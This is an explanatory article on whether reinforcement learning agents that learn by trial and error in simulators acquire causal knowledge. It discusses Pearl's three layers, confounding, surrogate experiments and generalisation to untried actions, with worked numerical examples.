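# Does trial and error in simulation give a reinforcement learning agent causal knowledge?

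## Reinforcement learning, simulators and three kinds of causal question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by acting and receiving numerical rewards. It was used to build the programs that mastered Go and chess, and engineers use it to train robots and driving systems, often first in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Because the agent acts and then observes what follows, its training resembles a long series of experiments, and experiments are the standard way to find out what causes what. Researchers disagree about how far this resemblance goes, and ask whether an agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator gains causal knowledge and, if it does, what that knowledge is about.

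### The learning loop

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), defines as follows. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The agent then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 percent as much as an immediate one.

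For an agent that drives a car, the state might consist of its speed, the distance to the car in front and whether that car's tail lights are on. The agent can brake hard, brake gently or hold its speed. It earns a small reward for each metre covered and a large penalty for a collision. One common family of methods keeps a running estimate, for every action in every state, of the total reward to come. If the estimate for gentle braking at twenty metres is 4 and a trial yields 6, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards 6, perhaps to 4.2. After many such corrections, the estimate is close to the average total that the action yields. This procedure doesn't require the agent to predict the next state. Some agents do learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Agents without one are called "model-free".

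An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never discover that another was better, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results are uncertain. The simplest way is to act at random some of the time. Exploring reduces reward in the short run, and a driving agent that explores will have accidents. Researchers often measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than the best possible policy would.

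### Learning from one's own actions and from other people's

In online learning, the agent learns from its own actions as it takes them, while in offline learning it has only a fixed record of actions, usually someone else's, and cannot try anything itself. An agent that stores its past trials and learns from them again is still an online learner as long as it keeps acting and adding to the store. Some systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned first from recorded games between human masters and then from playing.

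The distinction matters for causation because an offline learner may lack information that the original actor had. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, illustrate this with a driving example adapted from earlier work. A human demonstrator brakes on seeing the tail lights of the car ahead. The learner is trained on drone footage of this driving, which shows the cars' positions but not whether their lights are on. Whatever made the car ahead slow down affects both the demonstrator's braking and the chance of a collision, but the learner's data contain no sign of it. Such an unobserved common cause of an action and its outcome is called a confounder. A confounder can make an action look harmful just because people take it in dangerous moments. If an agent does the driving itself and can observe the tail lights, its data include what prompted it to brake.

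### What a simulator supplies

A simulator is a program that replaces the real environment and returns the next state and reward for any action the agent takes. Learning in a simulator is normally online learning. A driving simulator contains rules for tyre grip, the weather and how other drivers behave, and people wrote those rules or fitted them to recorded data.

Unlike a real road, a simulator can restore the exact state from half a second before a collision so that the agent can try a different action. It can also run as many trials as the computing budget allows, including ones that nobody would permit with real cars and pedestrians.

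A simulator also gives control over chance. A computer produces "random" numbers by a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If a simulated pedestrian steps into the road in the ninth second of one run, a programmer can run the scene again with the same seed, so that the same chance events recur, and change only what the car does. On a real road, chance events never recur in quite the same combination.

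These powers belong primarily to whoever runs the simulator. In ordinary training, each episode begins with fresh random numbers, and the agent receives only states and rewards. It does not choose the seed and usually cannot read it.

### Seeing and doing in two equations

The structural causal model is the standard tool for stating causal claims precisely. It has one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and background noise. The noise consists of the unmodelled chance factors that, together with the causes, fix what happens on one occasion, and the model includes a probability distribution over them. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that every standard reinforcement learning environment implicitly encodes such a model. A simulator fits the description almost literally, because its code supplies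 the equations and its random seed supplies the noise.

Their simplest example concerns a clinic with two treatments. Let U be a patient's age, rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, let X be the treatment (0 or 1), and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers. With one free coefficient set to 0.2, the model is:

- X = 1 if U < 0.8, and otherwise X = 0
- Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.2X, and otherwise Y = 0

The top line describes the physicians, who give treatment 1 to all but the oldest fifth of patients. The other line describes the disease. The youngest 40 percent of patients recover under treatment 0, but only the youngest 20 percent recover under treatment 1, so treatment 0 is better.

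Suppose a learner sees the clinic's records, which leave out age. Nobody on treatment 0 recovered, since all of those patients were old. A quarter of the patients on treatment 1 recovered (0.2 divided by 0.8). Treatment 1 therefore looks better in the records, although it is the worse treatment, because age confounds the comparison.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, writes do(x) for setting X to the value x. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with the chosen value and leaving everything else unchanged. The recovery rate is 40 percent under do(X = 0) and 20 percent under do(X = 1), which ranks the treatments correctly. An agent that assigned treatments by coin toss would carry out this replacement physically. The recovery rates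 it observed would approach 40 and 20 percent, even if it knew neither the equations nor any patient's age. The replacement can be a rule instead of a constant, as when an agent follows a policy that picks the treatment according to the patient's symptoms.

The clinic example also shows why more records would not have helped the offline learner. The records do not show how the 80 percent of patients who took treatment 1 would have fared on treatment 0. Without further assumptions about how the clinic works, the recovery rate under do(X = 0) could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent, and more records of the same kind would not narrow that range. A quantity is identifiable if the available kind of data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, so the effect of treatment 0 is not identifiable from these records.

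### Pearl's three layers

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) sorts questions into three layers by the information needed to answer them. All three kinds of question can apply to the same driving agent.

Association is the bottom layer. It covers questions such as how often a collision follows when this car brakes hard. The answer comes from watching and counting, and is written as the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x). This probability might well be high, because cars brake hard when something is already going wrong.

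Questions of intervention are about what an action would bring about, such as whether a car will avoid a collision if it brakes hard now. The probability is written P(y | do(x)) and reflects the effect of braking, regardless of what usually prompts the car to brake.

The top level consists of counterfactuals, which concern how a past event would have turned out under a different action. For example, if a car braked hard and did not collide, a counterfactual question is whether it would have collided had it held its speed. Pearl writes P(yₓ | x′, y′) for the probability that the outcome would have been y had the action been x, given that the action was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′.

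A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations. But knowing associations is not generally enough to predict what an intervention would do, and knowing the results of interventions is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions. Pearl's reason for the second limit is that nobody can take people who have had a drug and re-run the experiment on them without it. Resetting a simulator seems to offer a way around this difficulty, but whether it does is one of the points in dispute.

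Schulte and Poupart divide the top layer into what-if queries and hindsight counterfactuals. In a what-if query, we ask what would follow from another action in this situation, without using the outcome that occurred. For example, the car braked, but what if it had swerved? In a hindsight counterfactual, we ask what another action would have produced on this same occasion, given the outcome that occurred. For example, the car braked and still hit the barrier, so what if it had swerved? Including the outcome changes the problem because the outcome is evidence about the background noise. In the clinic example, a patient who fails to recover on treatment 1 cannot be among the youngest fifth.

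### Four things "causal knowledge" can mean

People disagree about reinforcement learning partly because "causal knowledge" can refer to several different abilities. The least demanding is predicting the effects of one's own actions. A driving agent can do this if it can predict what will happen if it brakes or holds its speed in each state it is likely to encounter.

It is much harder to predict the effects of any intervention, including changes to things the agent never sets, such as worn tyres or a lower speed limit for other drivers. An agent may have perfect estimates of what its own pedals do under the old conditions and still be unable to predict the effects of these changes, because its estimates don't separate the contribution of the tyres from that of the brakes.

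Answering hindsight counterfactuals is yet another skill, and the one an accident investigator needs. The investigator wants to know whether hard braking would have prevented a particular collision, given where the oil and the pedestrian were that day. Knowing that hard braking prevents nine collisions in ten does not settle that question.

Finally, the phrase can mean holding justified beliefs about causes in the real world. An agent might predict every event in its simulator, and even answer hindsight questions about simulated crashes, but still be wrong about real wet roads because the simulator gives wet asphalt far too much grip. Even if the simulator is accurate, one can ask what justifies the agent or its engineers in relying on it. Some people doubt that a trained network has beliefs at all, but they can still ask what its engineers may conclude from its success.

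### Five views

Whether trial and error in a simulator gives an agent causal knowledge depends on which of these achievements we mean. Five views recur in the literature, and several are compatible because their holders are often talking about different things.

- Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, hold that an agent exploring for itself learns causal effects, because it observes everything on which its own policy bases its actions and so leaves no room for a confounder.
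- Trials do reveal the effects of interventions, according to Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, but only of the interventions that the agent tried, and predicting the effects of untried ones takes a causal model.
- For Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, who draw on the philosopher James Woodward, classical reinforcement learning is at most a narrow form of causal learning, tied to the agent's own actions and the rewards they bring, whereas causal learning proper aims at the structure of the world.
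- Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove for a broad class of decision tasks that any agent which keeps its regret low across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.
- A view from the philosophy of science holds that a simulator can return only what follows from the assumptions its makers built into it, so that trials inside it yield facts about the program and not, by themselves, about the world.

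## The view that acting on an environment gives causal knowledge

Ordinary conditional probabilities can be a poor guide to the effects of actions, as they were in the clinic's records. Reinforcement learning still uses them, and many practitioners assume that they give the effects of actions. Schulte and Poupart tried to establish when this assumption is correct in a 2024 preprint, the final version of which was published in 2025. They conclude that an agent learning online does not need a causal model to estimate the effects of its actions correctly.

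### From acting to causation

An action and a reward can be correlated even if the action doesn't cause the reward. The reward might influence the action, or a confounder might influence both. The first is impossible because the reward comes after the action. Schulte and Poupart argue that confounders aren't a problem for an online learner either.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that an online learner carries out the policy that generates its data. Whatever that policy responds to must therefore be among the learner's own observations. If the learner observes every cause of its actions, no hidden factor can influence both an action and the reward that follows. It then makes no difference whether we treat the action as something seen or as something imposed:

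P(reward | observations, action) = P(reward | observations, do(action))

"Observations" has to cover more than the latest camera image. An agent may brake because of something it saw three seconds ago, so the formal version of the argument also conditions on a belief state, which summarises what the agent has inferred from its past.

The agent does not need to observe everything that affects the reward. Black ice makes braking less effective, but if the agent has no sign of the ice, the ice cannot influence its decision to brake. The agent learns how well braking works on average over icy and dry roads. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same point about the bandit problem, the simplest task in reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs. According to the paper, choosing machine x is the intervention do(x), so the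 payoffs follow P(Y | do(x)) even in a model where a hidden factor would otherwise influence both choice and payoff.

In the final version, Schulte and Poupart's condition is that the learner could itself execute the policy that produced the data. A learner with drone footage could not execute the rule "brake when you see tail lights", because it never sees tail lights. The condition holds for online exploration and for on-policy learning, in which an agent evaluates the same policy that generates its data. It can also hold for a learner that never acts. In Go the whole board is visible, so a program that studies the recorded games of masters sees the same positions they saw. Even then, observational and interventional probabilities are more likely to match for the next position than for the final result, because a strong player both favours certain moves and plays the rest of the game better.

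### Why seeing and doing coincide

The equality rests on a lemma about causal models. Let A be the action, Y any outcome of interest and X the set of things that the learner observes. If X includes every direct cause of A, then

P(Y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y | X = x, do(A = a))

The proof is short. A causal model gives the probability of a complete course of events as a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of that variable's value given its direct causes. Imposing the action a deletes a single factor, P(a | direct causes of A), and leaves the others as they were. So for any course of events that includes action a,

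probability when seen = probability when imposed × P(a | direct causes of A)

When the learner observes x, the last factor has the same value whatever the hidden variables and the outcome are, because x contains all the direct causes of A. To find P(y | x, a), we add up the probabilities of the courses of events that end in y and divide by the total for all outcomes. The common factor multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving the probability under do(a).

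If x leaves out a cause of the action, the factor varies with that hidden cause and no longer cancels, so it gives extra weight to the hidden conditions that made the action likely. The factor must also be greater than zero. If the agent never takes action a when it observes x, it has no outcomes to average, and the lemma does not apply.

When an exploring agent picks an action at random, the random number is a cause of the action that the agent may not observe. Schulte and Poupart show that this does not confound the estimate of the action's effect as long as the random number affects other variables only through the action. In a driving simulator, for example, the random number that selects an exploratory swerve must not also determine whether a pedestrian steps into the road.

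### The hockey player and the coach

The main example in the preprint concerns a hockey player who may shoot at the goal. Three facts are each true with probability 1/2, independently of one another: the player is healthy, the player is close to the goal, and the goalie is healthy. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, Schulte and Poupart use two equations:

- Shoot = PlayerHealth × Close
- Score = PlayerHealth × Close × Shoot × (1 − GoalieHealth)

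The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores only if the player meets both conditions and the goalie is not healthy.

Athletes who learn from their own games know their own health. When a healthy player shoots from close to the goal, the only unknown is the goalie's health, so the chance of scoring is 1/2. If someone orders the healthy player to shoot from the same place, the chance is still 1/2. The goalie's health is hidden in both cases, but it does not affect the decision to shoot.

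A coach watching from the stands can see where the player is but not whether the player is healthy. An injured player would not shoot from close range, so any player the coach sees shooting from there must be healthy. Half of these shots go in, because the goalie is unfit with probability 1/2. If the coach instead orders the player to shoot whenever the player is close, regardless of health, the player is healthy with probability 1/2. The chance of scoring is then 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

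| | Shot seen | Shot imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Player's health observed (player healthy) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Player's health hidden | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In a talk on the paper, Schulte and Poupart illustrated this with a coach of the Vancouver Canucks who studies the Edmonton Oilers, notices that half of their close shots score, and tells the Canucks to shoot whenever they get close. The Canucks score only a quarter of the time, and the coach wrongly concludes that they are worse players. He treated a shot only as an action, but in the Oilers' data it was also evidence that the player was healthy. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden factor U influenced the recorded action. Then p(u | x, a) generally differs from p(u | x), and the difference carries over to predictions that condition on the action.

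These errors also affect estimates of long-run reward. Suppose that a shot always ends the attack and that a player who holds back has an even chance of keeping possession near the goal. The coach is evaluating the rule "when close, shoot half the time". With the rate for shots seen, the expected number of goals V satisfies V = 1/4 + V/4, which gives 1/3. With the rate for imposed shots, V = 1/8 + V/4, which gives 1/6. A coach who used the first rate would expect twice as many goals as the rule would produce. When a learner does observe the causes of its actions, seeing and doing give the same probabilities of rewards and next states, and therefore the same long-run values, which are calculated from those probabilities.

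### What-if queries

The same condition lets an agent answer what-if queries. Suppose a healthy player close to the goal passes because an exploration rule randomly picked the pass, and we want to know the chance that a shot would have scored. Knowing that the player passed could change the answer only by revealing something about the causes of the pass. We already know the player's health and position, and the random draw is unrelated to the goalie. The chance is therefore 1/2, the same as for any healthy player who shoots from there.

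The decision to pass tells the coach about the player's health. Under the original rule, a player who is close to the goal and does not shoot must be injured, and an injured player cannot score, so the chance that a shot would have scored is 0. When health is hidden, the coach therefore has three different probabilities of a goal: 1/2 for a shot seen, 1/4 for a shot imposed on a player about whom nothing else is known, and 0 for a shot imposed on a player who chose not to shoot. Schulte and Poupart prove that the corresponding three probabilities are equal when the learner observes all the causes of the action.

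This result matters in practice because an agent improves its policy by estimating what would happen if it acted differently. If the current policy is to brake gently in some state, the agent's ordinary estimates already show whether braking hard would do better there. The result does not extend to hindsight counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular past episode if the agent had acted differently.

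### When the records are incomplete

The condition commonly fails when one agent learns from another that had better information. For example, a simulator can give a demonstrator the exact position of every object, while the robot learning from the demonstrations has only cameras. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) warns that data from agents with privileged sensors can produce biased policies in learners that lack them. In *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Briglia lists full observability, on-policy interaction and online learning among the restrictive conditions under which reinforcement learning has done well. Briglia expects confounding outside these conditions, especially where several agents interact.

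A learner that copies an expert can go badly wrong if it then treats its own choices as the expert's. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, imagine two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, but not of the expert's information, correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it has to guess. If it conditions on its guess as it did on the expert's choice, it predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. Treating the guess as an intervention gives the right probability, 1/2, because a guess made without knowledge of the prize's location is no evidence of where it is. As Ortega and colleagues point out, conventional reinforcement learning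 avoids the error by leaving the agent out of the probabilistic model and treating its actions as settings chosen from outside.

Data that a learner generated itself can also be confounded. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) calls a dataset confounded when it is missing a state that affects both actions and outcomes. Suppose that the hockey player keeps a log of every game, recording position, shots and goals but not health. The player decided whether to shoot partly on the basis of health, so the log is confounded in the same way as the coach's notes. Half of the close shots in the log scored, but always shooting from close range would score a quarter of the time. The player was an online learner in the ordinary sense, but the part of the system that learns from the actions never received the information that guided them.

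In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) found this problem in agents that plan with a simplified world model. Predicting every pixel of the next camera image takes a lot of computation, so engineers often build partial models, which predict the reward from a starting state and a list of actions without modeling the observations in between. In one of the paper's examples, an agent visits a forest, meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, and can either hug it or run away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. The plan "visit the forest, then hug" has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

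A sensible agent checks which kind of bear it has met before deciding whether to hug it. Suppose that it hugs 95 percent of the teddy bears it meets and 5 percent of the grizzlies. Then 95 percent of its hugs go to teddy bears, and the average reward after a hug is 0.95 − 0.025 = 0.925. A partial model trained on this experience predicts about 0.925 for the plan, nearly four times its real value. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, an agent that plans with this model will go to the forest, although staying at home is better. Even an agent that hugs every teddy bear and flees every grizzly averages only 0.5 in the forest.

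Rezende and colleagues compared 500 randomly generated policies in the forest example and found that the uncorrected model became more overoptimistic as the policy that generated its data improved. A skilled agent hugs only the bears that are safe to hug, so its data makes hugging look safe. They found similar problems in larger environments. In a small version of Pac-Man, planning with an uncorrected model earned visibly less reward. In a three-dimensional maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right, the uncorrected model predicted food too often at the end of a simulated walk, while the corrected model predicted it about half the time, which was the correct rate.

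Their remedy is to record something that lies between the agent's information and its action, such as the action that the agent intended before exploration could change it. The model still does not have to predict every observation. The hockey log would need a column for whether the player meant to shoot. Half of the close shots that players intended score, but none score when exploration forced the shot on a player who meant to pass, because these players are injured. The two intentions are equally common near the goal, so the average is 1/4, which is the correct scoring rate for always shooting from there, even though the log has no column for health. Without exploration the method would fail, since the log would contain no shots by players who meant to pass. The correction makes a model reliable when the agent changes its policy, but Rezende and colleagues do not claim that it protects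 against changes to the environment.

People may also not know what causes their own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a casino problem in which unobserved factors influence both which of two machines a gambler is inclined to play and how much the machines pay. In the usual version, one of these factors is how drunk the gambler is. The machines pay equally well on average when someone else assigns them, but the better machine for a given gambler depends on which one that gambler was about to choose. Gamblers who follow their inclinations and record their winnings therefore collect confounded data, even though they are learning from their own actions. One solution is to estimate the payout separately for each combination of intended and actual choice, much as in the corrected hockey log.

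Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program is in a better position than the gambler, because its interface defines its possible inputs, and these are the only possible causes of its outputs. This reply is good but incomplete. The lemma applies even to a large neural network whose inner workings nobody understands, because conditioning on all of the network's inputs is enough. But the forest agent was also a program, and its inputs included the sight of the bear. Its planning model went wrong because the engineers had not passed that input to it. Whether software meets the condition depends mostly on what engineers store and what they feed to each learning component, and a simulator makes it relatively easy to store everything.

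### Comparison with a randomised trial

The organisers of a randomised trial, like the coin-tossing agent in the clinic example, can compare average outcomes without recording any other causes of recovery, even ones nobody has thought of. An agent that chooses its actions in response to what it observes cannot rely on this comparison, because its actions are not random. Its estimates are causal only because it compares outcomes among occasions when its observations were the same.

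Random exploration adds some of the protection of a randomized trial. Under the common epsilon-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one it currently rates highest. With n actions available, the highest-rated action has probability 1 − ε + ε/n, and each of the others has probability ε/n. Because every action has a nonzero probability, the agent tries all of them in any state it visits often enough. In the original hockey example, an injured player never shoots, so even a complete log would contain no evidence of what happens when one does. An agent that explored at random would sometimes shoot while injured and so provide that evidence.

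Random exploration does not remove confounding from a log that omits injuries. If the player chooses at random between shooting and passing 20 percent of the time (ε = 0.2), a healthy player near the goal shoots 90 percent of the time and an injured one 10 percent. Healthy players then take nine-tenths of the close shots and score on half of them, while injured players never score, so the scoring rate in the log is 45 percent. This is only slightly closer to the correct 25 percent than the 50 percent logged without exploration. If the log also marked which shots came from the random draw, the player could use those alone as a small randomised trial. Healthy and injured players take them equally often, so a quarter of them score.

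A conventional trial also gives each treatment to a planned and usually substantial share of the patients, whereas an agent tries to earn reward while it learns, so it soon favours the actions that seem to work. If a driving agent with three actions and ε = 0.1 keeps the same favourite action in some state over 3,000 visits, it will take that action about 2,800 times and each alternative about 100 times. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the estimates for the alternatives will be about five times less precise if outcomes vary to a similar degree. In a state that the agent visits only 30 times, it will try each alternative once on average.

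Early luck makes this worse. If an action turns out badly the first few times by chance, its estimate falls and the agent rarely tries it again, so the error can last a long time. Errors that make an action look good tend to be corrected sooner, because the agent keeps taking the action and sees more of its results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats this as a general difficulty of sequential experiments, where actions must be assigned in a way that reveals what works, and the final analysis must remain valid even though earlier outcomes shaped the assignments. The lemma guarantees that an agent with complete records is estimating the right quantity, but the accuracy of its estimate depends on how often it has tried the action in that state.

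## The view that trials teach only the effects of the actions tried

Pearl accepts that an online learner with complete records can correctly estimate the effects of its own actions. Near the end of *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, he considers whether reinforcement learning can predict the effects of interventions as well as structural causal models can, and answers with "a qualified YES". He thinks an agent learns the consequences of the interventions it tries in training, but "ONLY those interventions", and needs a causal model to predict the effects of others.

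This is milder than Pearl's criticism of machine learning a year earlier. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) complained that learning systems worked almost exclusively in a statistical, "model-free" mode, and put deep learning on the bottom layer of the hierarchy, with curve-fitting. "Model-free" here means having no causal model, so an agent with a learned world model could still be model-free. His main target was systems that learn from data they did not help produce. In the same paper, he grants that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that planning programs learn them by carrying out the actions available to them. Both papers include the complaint about new interventions. Pearl's example in 2018 was a ban on cigarettes, which no learning machine had tried.

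### Learning about X by setting Z

Pearl illustrates the limit with an agent that can set one variable, Z, but must estimate the effect of another, X, which it has never set. *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives a medical example of the problem, in which Z is a person's diet, X is cholesterol and the outcome, Y, is heart disease. Doctors can assign diets, but they cannot directly set a patient's cholesterol.

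Suppose that diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and that, once doctors have assigned the diet, no hidden factor links cholesterol with heart disease. Then trials on diet alone are enough:

P(y | do(x)) = P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z))

The derivation has two steps. Diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, so it makes no difference once cholesterol is fixed, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | do(x), do(z)). Among people on assigned diets, no hidden factor links cholesterol with heart disease, so the risk of heart disease is the same whether low cholesterol is observed or imposed. P(y | do(x), do(z)) therefore equals P(y | x, do(z)), which is the ratio above by the definition of conditional probability. If 40 percent of the people on a diet end up with low cholesterol, and 32 percent of everyone on the diet both have low cholesterol and stay healthy, the chance of staying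 healthy under imposed low cholesterol is 0.32/0.40 = 0.8.

The result is useful even if nobody finds a way to set cholesterol directly, because it helps predict the effects of other diets. Suppose half of the people whose cholesterol stays high also remain healthy. Then 62 percent of people on the first diet stay healthy (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5). If a new diet also works only through cholesterol but lowers it in 70 percent of people, 71 percent should stay healthy (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5). Doctors could make this prediction after a short trial that measured only cholesterol, without waiting years to see who fell ill.

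Economists use a similar strategy, which *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) calls "encouragement design". Experimenters who want to know the effect of understanding a retirement plan can't make people understand it, but they can offer a randomly chosen group money to learn how it works.

### Two models that fit the same trials

The formula depends on assumptions that the agent may be unable to check from its trials. Suppose a hidden fair coin sets X and Y both to 1 on heads and both to 0 on tails, and X has no effect on Y. Whatever the agent does with Z, X and Y are both 1 in half of the trials, so the formula returns 0.5/0.5 = 1. But if someone forces X to be 1, the coin still determines Y, so the probability that Y is 1 is 0.5.

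In the second model, the coin fixes only X, and X fixes Y. The formula's answer of 1 is correct here. Trials on Z give the same results as before, with X and Y both 1 half of the time, so an agent that can set only Z cannot tell the two models apart. More trials on Z would not help, because the effect of X is not identifiable from them.

The diet trial has the same weakness. Perhaps cholesterol has no effect on the heart, and some people have a hidden trait that both lets the diet lower their cholesterol and protects their hearts. This would produce the same 40 and 32 percent, but the new diet would leave 62 percent of people healthy, as the old one did, rather than the forecast 71 percent.

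An agent can sometimes catch the mistake by varying Z. Bareinboim and Pearl point out that if the assumptions hold, the ratio must be the same at every setting of Z, so a ratio that changes would refute the assumptions. But a constant ratio doesn't prove them, since with the coin the ratio is 1 at every setting and the answer is still wrong.

Bareinboim and Pearl also identify exactly when trials on other variables are enough to determine the effect of X on Y. Unless passive observation already suffices, every causal path from the manipulated variables to Y must run through X, and the effect of X must be computable once those variables are cut off from their usual causes. Checking either condition requires knowing the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. This is why Pearl says that an agent without a causal model cannot tell whether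 its past trials determine the value of an untried action.

### What randomising an action leaves unsettled

The coin example illustrates that randomising a variable frees only that variable from confounding. An agent that randomises its actions learns what the actions do, but it may not learn which feature of the situation makes them produce reward.

Deng and colleagues make this point about recommender systems. An agent that picks articles for readers and observes their clicks learns the effects of its own recommendations, but it can still rely on a spurious correlation. Suppose that readers click on an article only if it is relevant to them, and that during training all the relevant articles, and no others, have clickbait headlines. The rules "recommend relevant articles" and "recommend clickbait" then select the same articles and earn the same reward. The agent's estimates of the click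 rates are correct, but it can't use them to choose between the rules. If publishers later put clickbait headlines on irrelevant articles, the clickbait rule fails.

To separate the two features, someone would have to vary the headline while keeping the article the same. Choosing randomly among the existing articles never does this, because each article always has the same headline. In some tests of trained agents, discussed later, the agent did pursue the wrong feature.

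One reply is that an agent can experiment on many things besides its individual actions, because it can change them through a sequence of actions. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives the example of someone who hears a rooster before every sunrise and comes to rely on it to predict the sun. Moving to a place without roosters would correct the error.

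They show that random behaviour is sometimes enough to find such errors. If some causal model fits the environment perfectly, random actions will eventually produce every kind of experience, which rules out any model that doesn't fit all of it. If even the best model makes some errors, the outcome depends on how often the agent visits situations that expose the misleading feature. In one environment they construct, this feature fails only in a state that the agent reaches by choosing the same action many times in a row. When the agent chooses randomly between two actions, each extra step halves its chance of getting there. With twenty steps, it gets there in about one attempt in a million, and a model fitted to the resulting data will keep relying on the misleading feature.

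Their remedy was to reward the agent for producing outcomes that contradict its own model. If the model links one feature to another, the agent earns a reward for producing a high value of the first together with a low value of the second. In a small grid world with keys, chests, food and a lamp, this produced more accurate causal models than random behaviour or training on the game's ordinary reward. However, Volodin and colleagues supplied the list of features by hand. An agent that learns from raw images would first have to discover that the rooster is a separate thing it could test.

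### Generalising to similar actions

Many practitioners would object that trained agents often do well with actions they have never tried. A driving agent that has braked at 40 and at 60 percent of full force can reasonably predict an intermediate effect at 50 percent. *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to an agent with a very large set of actions. The agent learns a numerical description of each action and uses the outcomes of actions it has taken to infer the outcomes of similar ones.

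*Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) tests this view most directly. In its main environment, a physics puzzle, the agent places tools such as ramps or trampolines to guide a ball to a goal. The agent trained on about half of the 2,111 tools. It then solved many of the puzzles using tools that had never appeared in its training, without practising with them first. An agent trained from scratch on the new tools needed around 3 million steps to do equally well.

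An agent can therefore act well with actions it has not tried. But for every tool, including the new ones, Jain and colleagues gave the agent recordings of a test ball hitting the tool from various directions and at various speeds. The agent therefore had data on how the new tools behaved outside the puzzle, and had to work out how that behaviour would apply to a new task.

The agent's success also fell gradually as the test tools differed more from those in training. When the researchers held out whole classes of tools, so that the agent trained with cannons and trampolines but faced fans and conveyor belts, its success dropped further but was still reasonable. A simpler method, which replaced the agent's preferred tool with the most similar one available, did well in training but poorly with new tools. Two tools can have similar descriptions but differ in the one respect that matters for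 the puzzle.

All of these methods assume that actions that are similar by some measure have similar effects. For braking, this holds until the wheels lock, and trials at 40 and 60 percent do not show whether they lock at 50. Predicting the effects of actions outside the range of past trials requires a stronger assumption. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) presents a method that can do this, but it assumes that actions linearly influence the hidden features through which they affect the outcome.

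The objection does show that Pearl's distinction between tried and untried actions is less sharp than it sounds. A driving agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so even its estimate of what ordinary braking will do comes from braking in similar states. Pearl's claim is strictly true only if the agent has tried the action in that exact state, or if someone has specified which differences between states don't matter.

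### Combining known actions

An agent also cannot, in general, work out the effect of a new combination of actions from the effects of the individual actions. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025) show this with a counterexample in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*. The counterexample is easiest to follow in terms of a case they discuss, companies that advertise through several channels.

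Let a company run social media adverts exactly when demand is high, which it can tell but the analyst cannot. It sends marketing emails in some of the periods when the adverts are running. In model A, a sale requires adverts, emails, high demand and some luck. In model B, the adverts are unnecessary, and a sale requires only emails, high demand and luck. If demand is high half of the time, and the other chance factors are also even, the probabilities of a sale are:

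| What the experimenter sets | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Adverts on | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Adverts off | 0 | 0 |
| Emails on | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Emails off | 0 | 0 |
| Adverts off and emails on | 0 | 1/4 |

The models make different predictions only for the case where demand is high and customers get emails without adverts. No trial on a single channel creates this situation. Switching off the adverts also stops the emails, and when the experimenter switches on the emails, the company still runs adverts whenever demand is high. An agent could repeat the first five experiments forever without learning whether it should save the money it spends on adverts.

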